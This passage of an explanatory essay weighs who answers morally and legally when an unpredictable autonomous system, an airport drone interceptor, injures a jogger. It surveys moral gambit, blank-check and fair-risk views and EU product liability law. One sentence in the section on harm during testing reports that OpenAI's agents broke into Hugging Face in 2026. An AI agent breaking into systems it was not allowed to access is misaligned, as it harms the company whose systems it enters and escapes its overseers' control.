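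*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues instead that any such gap results from institutions' deliberate or negligent choices, not from the technology. This is convincing when an army skips tests or keeps no records. It fits the interceptor less well, because the airport and the manufacturer took the precautions they knew of. But using a machine known to be unpredictable was still a choice, and some proposals for closing the gap are based on that choice.

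The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller points out that human soldiers also make fatal mistakes for which nobody is held responsible, and argues that autonomous weapons are a concern only if they widen this accountability gap. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies that nobody should accept the existing gap as inevitable. It adds that armies mostly use people and machines together, so the two cannot be cleanly compared.

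### Commanders and office-holders

Military law holds commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes only if the commanders had effective control, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. Taddeo and Blanchard argue that a commander may have neither the control nor the knowledge when an autonomous weapon does something unforeseen. Technical details also tend to get lost as information moves up the ranks, so a general may know less about a weapon's weaknesses than the soldiers who operate it. Better reporting could preserve those details, but it could not warn a general about behavior that nobody foresaw.

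A commander who limits a weapon's targets and area has more control over it and therefore more responsibility for what it does. Once a weapon has failed, its commander also has reason to expect it to fail again, so this doctrine covers a second failure much better than the first.

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that a senior official accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. The official's responsibility would come from this agreement and would not require a causal link to a particular killing. In exchange for the prestige of high office, the official would accept the blame if something goes wrong and the praise if it goes well. A ship's captain makes a similar commitment by answering for the crew's actions. Under their proposal, if no official is willing to accept this responsibility,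 the army should not use the weapons.

Taddeo and Blanchard object that responsibility attached to a role is responsibility in name only and can create scapegoats. But Champagne and Tonkens also require informed and unforced consent, and say that anyone who coerced an official into signing would arguably be responsible instead. Their proposal still has a weakness, because an official may sign on taking office, years before anyone builds the weapon in question, and so can consent voluntarily without being well informed.

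Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must divide up responsibility for risk in advance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that they must assign four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. These resources make the assignment more than nominal, but assigning the tasks does not settle who is to blame if everyone does their job well and a disaster still happens.

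### Responsibility without fault

Floridi's *Faultless responsibility* (2016) addresses harms that arise when many people's innocent actions combine. Floridi would hold everyone who contributed to such a harm fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. People could escape this by showing that they had no part in the interactions that caused the harm. This is meant to give everyone in the network of people a reason to improve the result, roughly as training a neural network sends an error back through its layers and adjusts the connections.

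Two Dutch court cases show how responsibility can depend on who is able to prevent a harm, even when nobody meant to cause it. The law allowed two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948, the Supreme Court held each of three cyclists fully responsible for riding abreast, because any of them could easily have ended the violation. In a 1931 case, four boats were moored side by side where the limit was three. The court held only the fourth boat responsible, because moving the others would have been much harder.

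Floridi accepts that this can be unfair, but thinks it is less unfair if everyone knows the rule beforehand. The rule could also make people too cautious. Careful members of a network may give up useful activities while reckless ones rely on the others' restraint.

Taddeo and Blanchard object mainly that the approach does not distribute blame or praise, which they consider necessary when a weapon does serious damage. It also requires investigators to work out who contributed, which states often keep secret.

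### The moral gambit

Taddeo and Blanchard think it is unfair to impose responsibility on people for effects they could neither intend nor foresee. But they argue that people who design, develop or deploy an unpredictable system can choose to accept that responsibility. These people hope that nothing unforeseen happens, and agree in advance to take the blame if it does. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a moral gambit.

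Those who take the gambit accept any blame as a judgement of their own character. They have to do so voluntarily, so no superior can order it and it can't come automatically with a job. They also have to be informed, so the institution should choose systems whose workings people can interpret directly, pass on what it knows about how they were built, and teach decision-makers about both the technology and the place where it will be used. The institution should weigh risks and benefits before deciding whether to use a weapon, justify the decision by the principle of necessity, and arrange audits and remedies for mistakes.

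The proposal makes most sense if people are to blame for the decision to take the risk. The head of security intended to use a machine that might do something unforeseen, understood that it might, and could have refused. All four conditions hold for that decision, though not all of them hold for the jogger's injury, which the head of security did not intend.

Suppose two airports make the same careful decision to use the same interceptor, and at one of them it injures a jogger wearing a flashing armband. Only that airport's head of security has an injury to answer for, although both decided equally well. Philosophers call this moral luck, and they disagree about whether it should affect blame.

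Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit for non-lethal autonomous weapons if the institution has reduced the risk of unintended deaths as far as possible. They classify weapons by purpose, so a machine meant to disable vehicles counts as non-lethal even though it might kill someone. They refuse the gambit for lethal weapons because it would risk other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack, and using a weapon that may unpredictably target them does not respect that immunity. Soldiers may have given up their right not to be killed, but only on the understanding that the enemy kills them deliberately and out of military necessity, and a death caused by a machine's unintended behaviour does not meet those conditions.

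Lethal and non-lethal weapons differ less sharply than they seem to. The airport's interceptor also puts other people at risk of physical harm, and the jogger never agreed to that risk. Conventional lethal weapons can cause unintended deaths too, as when an artillery shell misses its target. Taddeo and Blanchard object to lethal weapons insofar as they select and attack people unpredictably, so their objection would weaken if armies could make that selection highly predictable. They leave open how much risk of unintended death is acceptable in a non-lethal weapon.

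### Too little blame or too much

The philosopher Bartek Chomanski objected in 2023 that real institutions would probably enforce such a gambit badly. On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody. If armies treat highly publicised deaths this way, an officer who accepts responsibility for a non-lethal weapon has little reason to fear punishment when it harms someone. Officers might then use these weapons too often.

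Chomanski also worries that strict enforcement would make people too cautious. In the early 1980s, a team at the US Food and Drug Administration was ready to recommend approval of a new form of insulin after four months, when reviews averaged more than two and a half years. A supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. An officer might similarly leave a useful weapon unused, since people rarely get blamed for harm they failed to prevent.

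Lax enforcement is a worry for every scheme that relies on armies to judge their own members, including command responsibility. It matters more for the gambit because accepting blame is part of what makes the weapon's use permissible. If everyone involved knows that no one will be blamed, nobody has really accepted blame, and that part of the justification fails. Independent investigators would help, but Chomanski doubts that militaries would agree to meaningful scrutiny or that politicians would impose it.

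The worry about caution is harder to answer, because officers must accept the gambit voluntarily. Taddeo and Blanchard want a military organisation to justify decisions not to use a weapon as well as decisions to use one, which should discourage excessive caution. But if the organisation punishes an officer for declining a gambit, the next officer's acceptance will not be voluntary. The organisation could instead review refusals without penalising anyone, and ask another qualified person to decide. Chomanski does not recommend abandoning the gambit, and the objections mainly show that its effects depend on institutions that have not yet been shown to work.

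### Fair risk instead of blame

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that somebody must be to blame for every wrongful death. They compare autonomous weapons to other engineered systems, each of which has a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that morality or law requires of it. Suppose a bridge collapses in a once-in-300-years flood. If making it strong enough to withstand such a flood would have wasted money needed elsewhere, nobody is to blame for the deaths.

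Sometimes a single case can't show whether a product met its tolerance level. Suppose an anti-malarial drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most one in 1,000 people who take it. If one patient hallucinates, someone has to count the cases among other patients to find out whether the drug meets that standard. If it does, the drug company has done nothing wrong, though it may still be responsible in the sense that it owes the patient compensation.

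Simpson and Müller therefore focus on whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. They illustrate this with a population of 20 million in which everyone has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 people are expected to die. The table shows three ways to reduce that number.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
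| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but is objectionable because it makes a million people five times less safe. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer. Autonomous weapons could resemble G, because they could keep the army's own soldiers out of danger and expose enemy civilians to less risk than human troops would. Simpson and Müller permit the weapons only if they really do reduce the risk to civilians and the remaining risk is as low as technology allows. They want governments to test and license such weapons instead of banning them.

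Unpredictability makes the first requirement difficult to check. An army would have to estimate the risk to civilians before using the weapon, in places where the enemy is trying to mislead it. The right baseline is also open to dispute. If a government goes to war only because its own soldiers will be safe, the alternative for enemy civilians would have been peace, not a war fought by human troops. Simpson and Müller recognise that the weapons might make war more likely, and do not claim that their conditions are sufficient.

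Simpson and Müller could disagree with Taddeo and Blanchard even about a weapon with a known error rate. Suppose human troops would wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign and autonomous weapons would kill 60. Simpson and Müller could permit the weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard would still object that an army owes the 60 more than a lower death toll, because no person could meaningfully accept responsibility for their deaths. The objection has force, but so does the reply that the 40 civilians spared would probably rather live than be killed by troops who could be held responsible.

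### What negligence law requires people to foresee

Courts have to decide who pays as well as who is to blame. In a negligence claim, the injured person generally has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable kind of harm. In one case, oil spilled from a ship in Sydney harbour drifted to a wharf and caught fire. The Privy Council in London ruled in 1961 that the company operating the ship did not have to pay for the fire damage, because it could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water.

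People can be liable for a harm even if they could not have foreseen exactly how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. It exploded, which nobody could have expected, and burned him badly. The House of Lords still allowed the claim, because burns from a lamp were foreseeable.

The jogger's claim could therefore depend on how broadly a court describes the harm. Nobody foresaw that the interceptor would mistake an armband for a drone, but anyone could foresee that a machine firing nets might hit a person. Even if the court accepted the broader description, the jogger would have to show that the manufacturer or the airport took too little care. If their precautions were reasonable, the claim fails and the jogger bears the loss. A second jogger hit while wearing an armband would have a much stronger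 claim, because the first incident would have made the risk known.

Under strict liability, people may have to pay for damage however careful they were. Floridi gives the examples of people who keep animals, makers of defective products and operators of nuclear plants. Such liability implies no moral blame. It can also give companies a reason to look for dangers nobody has noticed, since they will have to pay for any damage those cause.

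### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends strict liability to software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), one of the directive's recitals treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

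The directive has been in force since December 2024 but covers only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) gives the original start as "after 9 December 2026". The 1985 rules continue to cover products marketed before 9 December, so under the original wording neither set of rules covered products marketed on that day. A correction in May 2026 brought them under the new directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their national laws into line.

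When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect is due to software or a missing safety update that they still control. Being able to send updates counts as control. So the interceptor's manufacturer probably couldn't avoid paying by arguing that the machine learned its mistake at the airport.

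The directive also makes complex defects easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely for the court to presume one. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

The development risk defence makes a form of foreseeability relevant again. A manufacturer does not have to pay if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Showing that nobody had thought of the defect is not enough. Engineers could have found the interceptor's fault by walking past it with a flashing light, so the defence would probably fail.

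It is less clear how courts should treat a fault that appears in one input out of a billion. Engineers could in principle find it by running enough tests, but may be unable to run that many. If courts count the fault as discoverable, AI developers will pay for nearly every defect; otherwise, people harmed by the rarest failures may get nothing. The answer may also differ between countries, because EU member states can keep existing national rules that exclude the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, or exclude it for specific types of product when the public interest justifies this.

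### Harm outside the directive

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless it is used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for work. If the interceptor wrongly brought down a drone, a hobbyist could claim for it but a film company could not. The directive excludes purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that a firm selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable if the agent injures someone, whereas JPMorgan leaves its agent's financial losses with the client.

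Harm during testing may fall outside the directive too, because manufacturers are exempt if they have neither marketed the product nor put it into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate about such harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A company in that position has no remedy under the directive, which gives only natural persons a right to compensation.

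The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament split over reviving them in October. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, and one Green member wants a new law to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the Act mainly requires companies to prevent harm, which does not by itself compensate people who are harmed.

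### Moral and legal answers to one injury

The jogger's broken wrist would have different consequences under each approach:

| Approach | Who answers for the injury |
|---|---|
| Command responsibility | Probably nobody, the first time |
| Blank check | The senior official who accepted responsibility in advance |
| Faultless responsibility | By default, everyone who had a part in causing it, even without fault |
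| Moral gambit | The engineers and the head of security, if they accepted the risk beforehand |
| Fair distribution of risk | Nobody is to blame, if the interceptor made passers-by safer and the remaining risk was as low as feasible |
| Negligence | Anyone who took too little care, which may be nobody |
| EU directive | The manufacturer, unless it proves a defence |

The manufacturer may owe the jogger money even if every engineer acted well. It can insure against such payments and include the cost in the interceptor's price, so the airports that benefit from it help pay for its mistakes. But nobody can transfer moral blame this way. If the head of security took the gambit, paying the jogger's medical bills would not remove the blame.

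A person can also be morally responsible for an injury that the directive does not compensate. If the manufacturer proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, the jogger gets no compensation under the directive. The head of security would still be morally responsible for the injury but would owe nothing under it, because the directive makes only manufacturers and other businesses in the supply chain liable.
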